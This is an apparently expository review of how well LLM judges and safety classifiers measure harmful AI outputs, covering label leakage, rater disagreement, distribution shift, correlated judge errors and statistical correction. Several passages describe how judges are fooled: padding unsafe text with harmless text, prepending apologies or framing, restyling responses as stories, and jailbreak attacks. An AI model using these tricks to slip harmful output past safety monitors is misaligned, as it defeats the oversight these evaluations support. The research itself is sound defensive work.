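Shang and colleagues checked for one cause of such differences without using more human labels. Some judges on their final panel came from the same companies as models under test, so for each of those models they replaced the related judge with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The share of actions judged safe changed by at most 2.0 points. This is reasonable evidence that the judges did not favor their own companies' models, but it does not rule out other differences in error rates.

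### Keeping tuning data separate

Developers often use human labels to improve a judge's instructions, set its threshold or choose among several judges. Measuring the finished judge against those same labels then overstates its accuracy, because the developer kept whatever happened to work on them. The HarmBench classifier and MagicSchool's evaluators both had this problem.

This bias also affects AURA-Eval to some extent. Shang and colleagues chose a panel of three judges for the final scoring after comparing all ten possible trios with the five-judge panel on their 243 human-labeled items, which covered action safety and two other kinds of label. The chosen trio matched the human labels on 74.7% of the items where it reached a majority. The bias is probably small, because they did not choose the most accurate trio, which scored 78.4%, but nobody tested the final panel on fresh labels.

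Dev and colleagues used DSPy, a tool that automatically rewrites a judge's instructions, to reduce the judge's error on synthetic examples. To create each example, one model wrote a response meant to deserve a particular score, and the researchers kept it only if a second model gave it that score. In a separate test, they compared the judge's scores under the original and rewritten instructions with human grades. Lower numbers in the results are better.

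| Judge | HarmBench: original | HarmBench: rewritten | Essays: original | Essays: rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.098 | 0.469 | 0.134 | 0.202 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.114 | 0.116 | 0.128 | 0.319 |
| GPT-4o | 0.105 | 0.138 | 0.119 | 0.333 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.146 | 0.149 | 0.129 | 0.300 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.133 | 0.153 | 0.136 | 0.137 |

The rewritten instructions never helped on these two benchmarks, and for GPT-4.1 on HarmBench they raised the error almost fivefold. Dev and colleagues suspect that the instructions overfitted to the synthetic examples, which probably did not resemble the real responses closely enough. Testing on more synthetic examples might not have revealed the increase in error.

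The simplest safeguard is to split the human-labeled responses before tuning begins, using one part to develop the judge and the other only for the final test. All responses to the same prompt should go into the same part, because otherwise the developer may tune the judge on one response and test it on a near copy. If the developer changes the judge after seeing the final results, the next test needs newly labeled responses.

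## When human raters disagree

A validation study treats the human label as correct, but people often label the same response differently. Suppose three of five raters label a response unsafe and the other two label it safe. A judge that labels it safe matches two raters but not the majority. "Agreement with humans" could mean agreement with one rater, the majority, the average rating or the full distribution of ratings. The best choice depends on why the raters disagree.

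### Three causes

Some disagreement is careless error, as when a rater overlooks one dangerous sentence in a long answer. Taking the majority label from several raters reduces such errors. If each rater independently gives the right label 85% of the time, the majority of three is right 94% of the time and the majority of five 97%.

Raters may also interpret an unclear policy differently. Suppose a user asks for help with a fraud, and the AI agrees to help but provides nothing useful. A policy that bans "harmful content" doesn't specify whether this is a violation. More raters would only give a more precise estimate of how many people favor each interpretation, whereas adding a sentence to the policy could settle the question. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) simulated choosing a judge in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* and found that one rating per item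 worked as well as three if the instructions covered ambiguous cases.

Finally, raters may understand the policy and still judge differently. One may want an AI to send anyone who mentions self-harm to a crisis line, while another thinks an abrupt referral drives people away. A stricter policy can make both give the same label, but only because whoever wrote it chose between their views.

The labels alone rarely show why raters disagree. Asking raters to label some responses a second time exposes carelessness, because careless raters contradict themselves. Clarifying the policy and relabeling shows how much of the disagreement came from the policy's wording.

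### Labels depend on the policy

In *Regime-Conditional Verification*, Sandoval and Topcu (2026) had GPT-5-Nano label two public datasets under a written policy like one a company deploying a model might use. Its labels matched PKU-SafeRLHF's own labels on 92.0% of 16,422 items (kappa 0.838) and WildGuardMix's on 93.0% of 11,708 items (kappa 0.766). The remaining 7–8% include policy differences, mistakes by GPT-5-Nano and mistakes in the original labels. Sandoval and Topcu describe both datasets' labels as human, but GPT-4 probably supplied most of WildGuardMix's, because people labelled only its small test set.

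Another test covered a clause that makes it a violation to agree to help with a harmful request, even if the response contains nothing harmful. Llama Guard 3 and Beaver, two classifiers that had not been trained on such a rule, caught these violations on PKU-SafeRLHF about 12 percentage points less often than violations of rules they had been trained on. WildGuard, whose training covers the clause, caught 91% of the violations of it.

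Sandoval and Topcu then built an add-on that reads a classifier's internal state, predicts which verdicts conflict with the new policy, and reverses them. On WildGuardMix, this raised WildGuard's agreement with the policy labels from 93.2% to 94.5% but lowered its agreement with the dataset's own labels from 98.7% to 95.7%.

The gap is much larger when two policies cover different harms. *CASTLE* (Jia, Lan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI responses are safe for a particular student, given details such as age, personality and emotional state. All 18 models averaged below 2.5 out of 5 when they saw only the student's question, yet Llama Guard 3 labelled 99.8% of these responses safe. Llama Guard 3 may have applied its own policy correctly, since advice that is harmless for most students can be risky for one who is severely depressed.

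### Three psychiatrists and 360 responses

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three certified psychiatrists rated 360 AI responses to invented mental-health messages, 90 each from GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2. The psychiatrists practiced with the rating scales together for 90 minutes, then worked independently without knowing which model wrote each response. They scored each response from 1 to 5 on eight factors, including empathy, correctness and potential harm.

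The study measured their agreement with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between the responses:

ICC = V(responses) / [V(responses) + V(raters) + V(remainder)]

V is variance. V(raters) is high if some raters are generally stricter than others, and the remainder covers all other inconsistency. An ICC of 1 means the raters gave identical scores, and researchers commonly call anything below 0.40 poor.

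The psychiatrists' intraclass correlation coefficients (ICCs) ranged from 0.087 to 0.295. The lowest was for "boundaries and ethical disclaimers", or how clearly a response conveys the AI's limits. Only about 9% of the variation in those scores reflected differences between responses.

Jafari and colleagues report that experts disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. Scores for responses that risked supporting suicidal thoughts differed from their mean by an average of 0.598 points, compared with 0.461 for responses about attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder. The figure was slightly higher, at 0.602, for responses that risked reinforcing hallucinations. These differences are modest on a five-point scale but awkward for safety testing, because experts agreed least on some of the most dangerous cases.

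The experts' boundaries scores differed too consistently for carelessness to be the explanation. Expert C gave 92% of responses a 2, including 163 of the 170 that Expert A gave a 4. In interviews, Expert C wanted the AI to state explicitly that it was not a professional, while Expert A was satisfied if a response suggested professional help and did not pose as therapy.

Jafari and colleagues conclude that the experts hold incompatible clinical philosophies that better measurement cannot reconcile. The interviews support real differences of judgment, but an unclear rubric could have produced the same scores. If the rubric had stated whether a 4 requires an explicit disclaimer, much of the gap in scores would probably have disappeared, even if the experts still disagreed about whether the rule was wise. The study also has no repeat ratings, so it cannot show how consistent each expert was.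 The direction of the harm scales is unclear too, because the paper describes 5 as the best score on every factor but interprets Expert C's high harm scores as a sign that C saw more danger.

### Why another panel agreed

Jia and colleagues had ten expert annotators rate 4,000 responses for CASTLE and found an ICC of 0.87 for the overall safety score. Part of the gap could come from the form of the statistic. The psychiatrists' figures describe a single rater. The ICC for the average of k raters is higher, because individual quirks partly cancel:

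ICC of the average = k × ICC / [1 + (k − 1) × ICC]

For the psychiatrists' boundaries scores, averaging three raters raises the ICC from 0.087 to 0.22. Across all factors, their single-rater ICC was 0.269, and averaging ten raters who agreed equally little would give an ICC of 0.79. Jia and colleagues do not specify whether their ICC of 0.87 is for a single rater or an average. If it is for an average, the single-rater ICC is only 0.40.

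Other statistics suggest that most of the gap is real. Both studies rated empathy and calculated Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, and does not rise just because a study averages its raters. It was −0.02 for the psychiatrists and 0.77 for the CASTLE annotators. There are several possible reasons:

- **More context.** The CASTLE annotators saw a profile of each student. The psychiatrists had to picture the patient, and as one put it, "I might imagine a different person than you do."
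- **A wider range of quality.** If the variance between responses is 1.0 and the raters' disagreement adds 0.5, the ICC is 0.67. With the same disagreement but a variance between responses of only 0.1, it is 0.17. CASTLE's sample mixed answers written with and without the student's profile, and in one test the profile raised a model's average score from 2.2 to 4.2.
- **Less independence.** CASTLE's annotators could consult an annotation lead when unsure, which clears up misunderstandings but can also spread one person's opinion.
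- **Shared shortcuts.** Jia and colleagues paid each annotator $100, or 2.5 cents per response. People who read quickly may agree because they all rely on something obvious, such as length.

The studies differ in all these ways at once, so nobody can tell how much each difference matters. But the psychiatrists' results show that expertise and a detailed rubric are not enough to produce agreement.

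### Close comparisons

Raters also disagree more when the models they compare are similar in quality. When Meta evaluated Llama 2's chat models, three people compared each pair of responses on a seven-point scale. Their agreement, measured with Gwet's AC2, ranged from 0.37 when the two models had similar win rates to 0.55 when one was clearly better. A developer comparing checkpoints from one training run should expect agreement toward the bottom of such a range.

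Gwet's statistics have the same form as kappa but estimate chance agreement differently. AC1 is for unordered categories, and AC2 gives partial credit for near misses on an ordered scale. The difference matters when one label is rare. Suppose two raters each flag 5 of 100 responses as unsafe and overlap on only one, so they agree on 92. Chance agreement is 90.5% under kappa, which gives a score of 0.16. Under AC1 it is 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 9.5%, which gives 0.91. Both scores are calculated correctly, but the high AC1 mostly reflects agreement about safe responses. An AC2 of 0.5 therefore cannot be compared with a kappa or an ICC of 0.5.

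### Does human agreement cap judge agreement?

A judge can agree with human raters more often than they agree with each other, so the common claim that it cannot is false if taken literally. For example, two raters who are each right 85% of the time, with independent errors, agree on 74.5% of yes-or-no labels. A perfect judge would agree with each of them 85% of the time, and with the majority of three such raters 94% of the time.

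The same can happen when the disagreement is a real difference of judgment. Suppose five raters are unanimous on 70 of 100 responses and split three to two on the rest. Two raters chosen at random agree 82% of the time. A judge that always gives the majority's answer agrees with a randomly chosen rater 88% of the time. No judge can agree with individual raters more often than that, because no other answer would match more of them.

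Rater disagreement also limits how well a judge can correlate with graded scores. If the judge shares none of the raters' quirks, its correlation with their average score cannot exceed the square root of that average's reliability. For the psychiatrists' boundaries scores, the limit is √0.223 = 0.47. A correlation of 0.4 would be close to the maximum for these scores but poor on CASTLE.

A fair comparison between judge and human must also measure both against the same target. In CASTLE, Claude Haiku 4.5's scores had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the average of the ten annotators, and the typical correlation between two annotators was 0.85. These figures are not directly comparable, because an average is easier to match than an individual. If every pair of annotators correlated at 0.85, each would correlate at about 0.91 with the average of the other nine, so the judge probably trails a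 typical annotator. Comparing the judge and each annotator with the average of the other nine would test this directly.

### One label or the spread of ratings

Most developers reduce several ratings to one label, either by majority vote or by having a reviewer settle disputes. Calculating sensitivity and specificity requires a single label, voting removes much of the careless error, and a filter must either block a response or pass it. When the policy is the developer's own, the people who wrote it can also legitimately decide what it means in a disputed case.

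Jafari and colleagues object that a compromise rating may not reflect any expert's view. If Expert A gives a 4 and Expert C a 2, the average of 3 matches neither expert's standard. They doubt that longer discussion would help, because experts who talk until they agree may only be conforming. They recommend asking raters to declare their clinical approach in advance, keeping the ratings for each approach separate, and sending the most disputed kinds of response to human review. Separate ratings preserve information that a vote discards, but someone must still decide which approach a deployed system will follow.

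Guerdan and colleagues argue that even the full distribution of votes can mislead if each rater had to pick one label. Consider two comments:

| | Accept only "safe" | Accept only "unsafe" | Accept either | Vote "unsafe" if forced to choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comment 1 | 60% | 40% | 0% | 40% |
| Comment 2 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 40% |

A strict filter might block anything that at least half of the raters could reasonably call unsafe. It should block only Comment 2, but the votes for the two comments are identical. Guerdan and colleagues prove that the missing information cannot be recovered from votes unless the instructions cover such cases, for example by adding a "maybe" option. They propose instead letting raters select every label they find reasonable. This also makes comparisons with judges fairer. If people tend to answer "safe" when both labels fit and a judge tends to answer "unsafe",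 forcing a single choice makes the judge look wrong even though it would also select both labels if allowed.

According to the final version of the paper, judges chosen by the standard method performed up to 31% worse than those chosen by the new one in tests on 11 rating tasks with nine commercial LLMs. In one toxicity task, the new method ranked Mistral Small as the best judge, while the standard method ranked it second worst.

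But the toxicity data contained only forced choices, so the researchers had to assume how many raters who did not choose "toxic" would also have accepted that label. An earlier version of the study shows how much the results depend on this assumption. The table gives the share of comments on which a judge and the human ratings led to the same filtering decision.

| Assumed share who would also accept "toxic" | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Mistral Small |
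|---|---|---|
| 0% | 61% | 6% |
| 10% | 66% | 26% |
| 20% | 68% | 52% |
| 30% | 55% | 84% |
| 40% | 42% | 100% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the standard method's choice, is the better judge up to 20%, and Mistral Small is better from 30%. The argument that forced choices lose information holds in either case, but picking the right judge for this task would require real ratings of which labels people accept.

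A developer who already has several labels per response can check whether the disagreement affects a decision. Suppose three raters label 100 responses from a checkpoint. All three flag 6 responses, exactly two flag another 4, and only one flags another 10. The violation rate is 6% if all three raters must agree, 10% if a majority must, and 20% if one flag is enough. If a second checkpoint has a lower rate under all three rules, the developer can prefer it without resolving the disputes. If the checkpoints' ranking depends on the rule, the developer must first decide whose judgment counts.

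## How judges perform on outputs unlike their validation data

A judge's error rates can change under distribution shift, when the responses it scores differ from those on which researchers measured the rates. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit of safety judges accepted at the machine-learning conference ICML, names three kinds of shift. In model shift, the responses come from a different model, with a different style and different typical mistakes. In attack shift, someone designed the prompts to get past the model's safety training, which can produce garbled or half-compliant responses. In data shift, the topic is harder to judge. Subtle propaganda, for example, is harder to recognize than explicit violence. A developer who tests a new model against jailbreaks may face all three at once.

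### Responses from a different model

In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how judges' accuracy changes when only the models producing the answers change. They trained three models as judges on answers from older, weaker models, then tested them on answers from newer, stronger ones. The judges compared pairs of answers from the same model, one right and one wrong. On competition mathematics, they were 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points less accurate on the newer models' answers. Some of that drop may be because stronger models make subtler mistakes. But retraining the judges on newer answers raised their accuracy on those answers by 0.3 to 7.6 points, so outdated training data probably caused part of the drop. These losses are moderate, and they were measured on mathematics, not safety.

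A new model may also write in a different style. To isolate the effect of style, Eiras and colleagues had a language model rewrite the 100 responses from their comparison of four classifiers as bullet points, news reports and stories. A person who labeled the rewritten responses agreed with the original labels on at least 99% of them, so the true violation rate stayed at about 50%. The table compares the original responses with the stories. The last column is calculated from the two error rates.

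| Classifier | Unsafe responses missed | Safe responses flagged | Violation rate it would report |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% → 36% | 22% → 14% | 55% → 39% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% → 70% | 10% → 4% | 30% → 17% |
| WildGuard | 2% → 12% | 12% → 6% | 55% → 47% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% → 2% | 12% → 18% | 54% → 58% |

The HarmBench classifier missed 12 more of the 50 unsafe responses when they were written in a more literary style, a 24-point rise in its miss rate. A model that changed only its style in this way would have appeared to that classifier to cut its violation rate by 16 points. Bullet points changed no classifier's accuracy by more than two points.

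Accuracy on the original responses did not predict how well a classifier resisted deliberate manipulation. WildGuard was the most accurate of the four on the originals, but it missed every unsafe response when the researchers surrounded the unsafe text with enough harmless text. The HarmBench classifier resisted this much better, but it also failed when the added text was very long.

### Apologies and other framing

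Models often apologize when they refuse a request, so a judge may learn to treat an apology as a sign of safety. *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) tested 11 LLM judges for this on 2,303 pairs of responses to safety-related prompts.

In one test, the judge compared a response with a copy that began with an apology. The harmful content was identical, so the right answer was a tie. The researchers subtracted the original's win rate from the apologetic copy's win rate. The difference reached 98% for GPT-4 Turbo. It was about −49% for Command R, which preferred responses without the apology, and close to zero for Command R Plus.

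The 98% figure overstates the effect on ordinary comparisons, because the apology was the only difference between the two responses. In a more realistic test, the judges compared responses from two different models, and the researchers added an apology to every response from one model. That model's win rate changed by up to 15 points, and by more than 2 points for nine of the 11 judges. Changing the order of the responses had a larger effect, up to 29 points for Claude 3 Haiku.

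The judges agreed with the human majority on 62–71% of pairs, but those that agreed more often were not reliably more resistant to cues such as apologies. Command R Plus was among the judges that agreed least with people, yet apologies hardly affected it. Ordinary validation data can hide this problem, because if most of the safe responses in a test set contain an apology, a judge that only detects apologies will agree well with the human labels.

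Those judges date from 2023 and 2024, and some newer ones are much more robust. *Style Over Substance* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026) added fixed text before or after 600 otherwise unchanged responses. The most effective addition switched 19.9% of GPT-4o-mini's correct "unsafe" verdicts to "safe", but only 0.4% of Claude Haiku 4.5's. A different addition switched 12.3% for Llama Guard 4, a classifier built for moderation. No addition switched more than 1.2% for OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, which is less than its normal variation when it judged the same text several times.

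Repeating the judgment does not solve the problem. Llama Guard 4 made the same mistake on 11.9% of the harmful responses in all three runs. Clearer instructions helped much more. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-4o-mini to ignore tone and framing and grade only the harmful content, which reduced the share of its correct "unsafe" verdicts that the addition switched from 19.9% to 1.7%.

Safety training can change how often a model apologizes, which matters when checkpoints are compared using a judge that rates apologetic responses as safer. If a later checkpoint apologizes more often but then gives the same harmful answers, the judge will record an improvement.

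### Harder topics

Judges also perform unevenly across topics. In Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's study, no judge agreed with people on more than 59% of the self-harm pairs, while the best agreed on 78% of those about child sexual abuse material. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, the framing that misled GPT-4o-mini most often did so on 46% of harmful responses about disinformation but on none of the 17 about malware and hacking.

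*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that judges were generally poor at identifying problems with advice in regulated fields such as finance and better at recognizing explicit harm such as violence. The study measured how consistently judges agreed with themselves and each other. It used no human reference labels, so it can't show which verdicts were wrong.

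A classifier may also fail on a new topic because its training covered a different policy. Biskupski and Kleber (2026), in *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, tested specialized safety classifiers on new criteria, such as whether a response could damage a company's reputation. ShieldGemma performed about as well as random guessing across the tasks, and Llama Guard 3 did poorly on reputational harm. On average, the specialized models did worse than Qwen2.5 7B, a general model of similar size.

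### The "Coin Flip" audit

The ICML audit examined all three shifts together. It tested 100 harmful requests from HarmBench on four open models (Gemma 3 1B, Gemma 3 27B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 32B), both as plain requests and with four automated attacks. Some of these attacks use a judge's verdicts to guide the search for a successful prompt.

People labeled 6,642 of the resulting responses on a scale from 1 (clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance). The researchers labeled 2,370, and contractors labeled the rest. Responses that scored 3 or more counted as harmful, including those that partially complied with heavy caveats. As in HarmBench, a response could count as harmful even if its instructions would not work.

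The researchers then tested four judges: Llama Guard 3, the HarmBench classifier, Aegis-Guard and JailJudge. They balanced the data so that half of the responses for each combination of model and attack were harmful, which left 2,746 responses. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The judges' average accuracy was 53% or 57% (the paper gives both figures). The HarmBench classifier, whose makers had reported 93.2% agreement with people, was right on 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's responses to plain requests and on 58% of Gemma 3 27B's.

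Low accuracy can just mean that the threshold is in the wrong place. To check, the researchers calculated the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This curve plots sensitivity against the false alarm rate as the threshold moves. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful response scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting as half. Suppose two harmful responses score 0.9 and 0.4, and two harmless ones score 0.6 and 0.2. Three of the four harmful–harmless pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.75. A perfect judge has an AUROC of 1, and a random one 0.5.

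JailJudge's AUROC on Llama 3.1 8B's responses ranged from 0.48 to 0.64, depending on the attack, so moving the threshold could not have made it accurate on these responses.

#### What the human labels leave out

The audit's near-chance results apply only to responses that the fine-tuned version of StrongREJECT had already flagged as harmful. The researchers filtered the responses this way before any human labeling, which saved a great deal of work because one attack made up to 10,000 attempts per request and most failed.

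The filter removed negatives, such as plain refusals, that almost any judge would label correctly. One judge had already mislabeled the harmless responses that remained, and others may well do the same. Accuracy on this set is therefore probably much lower than accuracy on everything the models wrote.

The filter also removed any harmful responses that StrongREJECT had missed. Nobody knows how many there were, so the audit cannot measure any judge's sensitivity over all outputs.

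The paper appears to have swapped two percentages in describing its data. It lists 1,437 of 6,642 responses as harmful (78%) and 5,205 as harmless (22%), but 1,437 is 22% of 6,642. The counts appear to be right, since the paper also reports that the number of responses falls as the harm score rises. If so, people confirmed only 22% of StrongREJECT's flags.

Judges can also miss most of the harmful responses to adversarial prompts. In *The Missing Compliance Class*, Bin Safi (2026) had eight models sort the same 900 responses into refusals, evasive answers, compliant answers and gibberish. On one set, Llama 3.1 8B agreed with the reference judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, on 78.0% of responses but never used the "compliant" label, which Gemini gave to 14.2%. Labeling every response a refusal would have matched Gemini on 71.6%.

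Many of the missed answers presented harmful material as fiction or history, and the small judges labeled them as evasion. The five larger or reasoning-based judges estimated the compliance rate at between 7.4% and 19.9%. These figures may be too low, because a small human-labeled sample implied a rate of about 28%. Counting how often a judge uses each label is easy and would have revealed Llama's failure immediately.

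### Scaling a success rate by precision

An attack can appear more successful only because it makes more attempts. Evaluators often count an attack as successful if the judge flags any of the responses to a request. Suppose a judge wrongly flags one in 1,000 harmless responses, and its errors are independent. It then has a 63% chance of flagging at least one of 1,000 harmless responses.

The audit's authors adjusted for false alarms by multiplying the reported success rate by the judge's precision:

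adjusted success rate = reported success rate × precision

If Attack A has a reported success rate of 90% and the judge's precision on it is 20%, the adjusted rate is 18%. If Attack B has a reported rate of 50% and the judge's precision on it is 60%, the adjusted rate is 30%, which puts B ahead of A. Similarly, in the audit, Best-of-N, an attack that depends on making many attempts, had the highest reported success rate but the lowest adjusted rate.

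The adjustment removes false alarms but doesn't add the harmful responses the judge missed. Suppose a judge flags 10% of responses, 60% of the flags are correct, and 2% of the responses it passes are harmful. The adjusted rate is 10% × 60% = 6%, but the true rate is 6% + (90% × 2%) = 7.8%. Precision also varies with the prevalence of harmful responses, so a precision figure measured on one model and attack should not be used for another.

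The formula works for an evaluator who stops at the first flagged response to each request. If the judge flags ten responses to the same request and each flag has an independent 20% chance of being correct, the chance that at least one is correct is 1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%. Responses to the same request usually resemble each other, so the real chance would be lower. The researchers advise evaluators to collect several flagged responses per request.

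### Judges that make the same mistakes

Adding more judges seems an obvious remedy, but it works poorly if they tend to be wrong about the same responses. The audit measured agreement among its four judges with a concordance score:

concordance = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The agreement score is 1 when the judges are unanimous about whether a response is harmful, 0.19 when they split three to one, and 0 when they split evenly. For several of the 100 requests, the judges were nearly unanimous but consistently disagreed with the human labels.

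One judge was right on only 17% of the responses that all the other judges had labeled incorrectly, and another was right on 30%. If the judges' errors were independent, each should have done about as well on these responses as on the rest.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how much information a panel loses in this way. Nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The reference label for each item was the majority verdict of 100 people. Kohli calculated the effective number of independent votes as

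n_eff = k / [1 + (k − 1) × φ]

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the panel was worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 1/0.391 = 2.6.

The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of items, compared with 71.8% for its best member. Kohli estimated that nine independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. Even unanimous verdicts were right only 90.9% of the time. The task was not about safety, and many items were ambiguous to people too, so the exact figures will not carry over. But a similar calculation for judges comparing responses from RewardBench gave 2.0 effective votes.

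Judges can also share errors, so agreement between them is limited evidence that they are correct. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 mini agreed with three other judges on an average of 98.1% of verdicts, but that figure doesn't measure how often all four are wrong.

Combining judges with opposite biases can make a panel more robust. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant built a panel of three that included one judge favoring the first response and another favoring the second. It was more robust than their larger panels, though apologies and response order still affected its judgments.

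### Studies that found high agreement

Other researchers have found that judges agree closely with people. *LPS-BENCH* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on long tasks with simulated tools, such as booking tickets or managing files. DeepSeek-R1 judged the full record of each agent's plans and actions against a safety criterion written for that case. One criterion required the agent to notice that "product leads" was an undefined group before buying tickets for its members.

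To check the judge, two people independently labeled 216 records as safe, unsafe or a technical failure without seeing its verdicts. The researchers also chose the records without using those verdicts. The two people agreed on 210 records, and the judge matched their label on 202 of these, or 96.2%. Counting all six disputed records as errors would lower agreement to 93.5%.

The records came from three models with very different safety levels, which made part of the task easier. In the published results, the judge rated Claude 4.5 Sonnet safe in about 79% of cases, DeepSeek-V3.2 in 15% and Qwen3-8B in 6%, averaged over the nine types of risk. Calling every Claude record safe and all the others unsafe would match about 86% of these verdicts. The judge did better than that, but such a rule would not work for checkpoints from one training run.

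Biskupski and Kleber tested 37 general-purpose models as judges on 534 items covering eight tasks. GPT-4o scored highest, with an F1 of 0.96. They concluded that many models with at least 32 billion parameters, and a few smaller ones, are adequate for basic quality and security checks. But one person supplied all the reference labels, and only 34 items concerned jailbreaks. They also did not test whether the judges could be manipulated, so their conclusion does not extend to adversarial tests.

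In *Chain of Risk* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini Flash 3 agreed with three human annotators at least as well as the annotators agreed with each other. The judges and annotators gave final responses identical scores on a five-point scale 86.7% of the time. The comparison used only 80 samples, but it covered several kinds of safety failure and tested newer judges than the ICML audit did.

### How both sets of results can be right

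Much of the disagreement may come from how researchers chose the items. The figures in this table are not directly comparable, but they tend to be higher for samples with fewer deliberately difficult cases.

| Study | How the researchers chose the items | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *A Coin Flip for Safety* | Only responses that another judge had flagged, then balanced | 53% or 57% average accuracy |
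| *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) | Extra items on which judges disagreed, ambiguous items dropped | 78% agreement for GPT-4o, 77% for Llama Guard |
| Chen, Hu and colleagues | Chosen without regard to the judge's verdict, disputed items dropped | 96% agreement |
| Biskupski and Kleber | Curated sets with roughly balanced labels | F1 of 0.96 for the best judge |

One judge could produce results at both ends of this range. Suppose an attack yields 10,000 responses, of which 9,000 are plain refusals that the judge always labels correctly. The other 1,000 look harmful, but only 220 are, and the judge labels all 1,000 at random.

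| Type of response | Number | Labeled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Plain refusal | 9,000 | 9,000 |
| Looks harmful but is harmless | 780 | 390 |
| Harmful | 220 | 110 |
| **Total** | 10,000 | 9,500 |

The judge is 95% accurate on the full set and 50% accurate on the responses that look harmful. It would label 5% of the responses as harmful, but only 2.2% are.

Differences in task difficulty probably explain some of the rest. DeepSeek-R1 had a specific criterion for each case and a record of the agent's actions, while the judges in the ICML audit had to decide whether a strange or partly compliant response had crossed a general line, and people may reasonably disagree about where that line is. The judges also differed in ability. All four in the audit date from 2024, so the audit does not show how current frontier models would perform on the same responses.

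No study has yet separated these explanations by testing one judge on both kinds of task and both kinds of sample. A useful first step would be for people to label a random sample of everything the audit's models wrote, including the responses that StrongREJECT passed. Researchers could then score the existing judges on that sample and on the flagged responses, using the same human labeling rules for both.

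## Correcting a judged score with human labels

A developer can correct the violation rate measured by a judge using the judge's false positive and false negative rates, which are estimated from human labels. If the judge is weak or there are few labels, the corrected rate can be less precise than an estimate from the human labels alone.

### Working back from the judged rate

Write θ for the prevalence and p for the share of responses that the judge flags. The earlier formula for the reported rate is then

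p = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

Collecting the terms that contain θ gives

p = (1 − specificity) + θ × (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

and solving for θ gives

θ = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimate, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests. The earlier judge had a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, and it reported a violation rate of 6.7%. The estimate is (0.067 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.017 / 0.85 = 2%, which is the true rate.

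The size of the correction depends on the rate itself. An uncorrected rate is too high when violations are rare and too low when they are common. For this judge, false positives and false negatives cancel at a true rate of 33%. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether two reviewers of a scientific paper had made the same criticism, with an estimated sensitivity of 87.1% and specificity of 96.8%. Correcting for those error rates lowers a raw share of 5% to 2.1% and one of 8% to 5.7%, but leaves 20% unchanged.

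*Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses the same relation to convert a safety limit into a limit on the judge's flag rate. If at most 1% of responses may be unsafe, the judge above should flag at most 5% + 0.85 × 1% = 5.85%. A model's flag rate has to be clearly below that figure to pass, because the flag rate and the judge's error rates are all estimates.

### When the correction becomes unstable

The denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that flags safe and unsafe responses equally often. Dividing by J magnifies every error in the numerator. If the flag rate is off by one percentage point, the estimate is off by 1.2 points when J is 0.85 and by 10 points when J is 0.1. When J is 0, the flag rate doesn't depend on the true rate, so no correction can recover the true rate.

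Even with a good judge, small changes in specificity can change the estimate substantially when violations are rare. In the example above, the estimate would be 3.1% if the specificity were 0.96 and 0.8% if it were 0.94. If the judge flagged only 4% of responses, which is less than the expected number of false alarms, the formula would give −1.2%, which developers usually report as zero.

*Catching One in Five* (2026) studied a judge of AI agents that carry out transactions. The judge caught roughly a fifth of the known failure patterns and flagged nothing in one batch. The paper concludes that a flag rate of 0% cannot bound the true rate without independent human data. This conclusion holds only if the judge's sensitivity to the failures in that batch is unknown. If it were known to be 20%, finding no flags among 1,000 independent responses would put the true rate below about 1.5%. But a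 judge may be unable to detect a new kind of failure, in which case finding no flags is compatible with any true rate.

### An interval that includes the calibration labels

A corrected rate has two sources of sampling error: the responses that the judge scored and the smaller calibration set that people labeled. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give an interval that includes both. Its core is the variance

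Var(θ) = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × sp(1 − sp)/m₀ + θ² × se(1 − se)/m₁] / J²

where n is the number of judged responses, m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of human-labeled safe and unsafe responses, and se and sp are sensitivity and specificity. The approximate 95% limits are θ ± 1.96 × √Var(θ). Before applying the formula, Lee and colleagues add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each calibration count. Without this step, a judge that got 50 out of 50 safe responses right would appear to have no uncertainty in its specificity.

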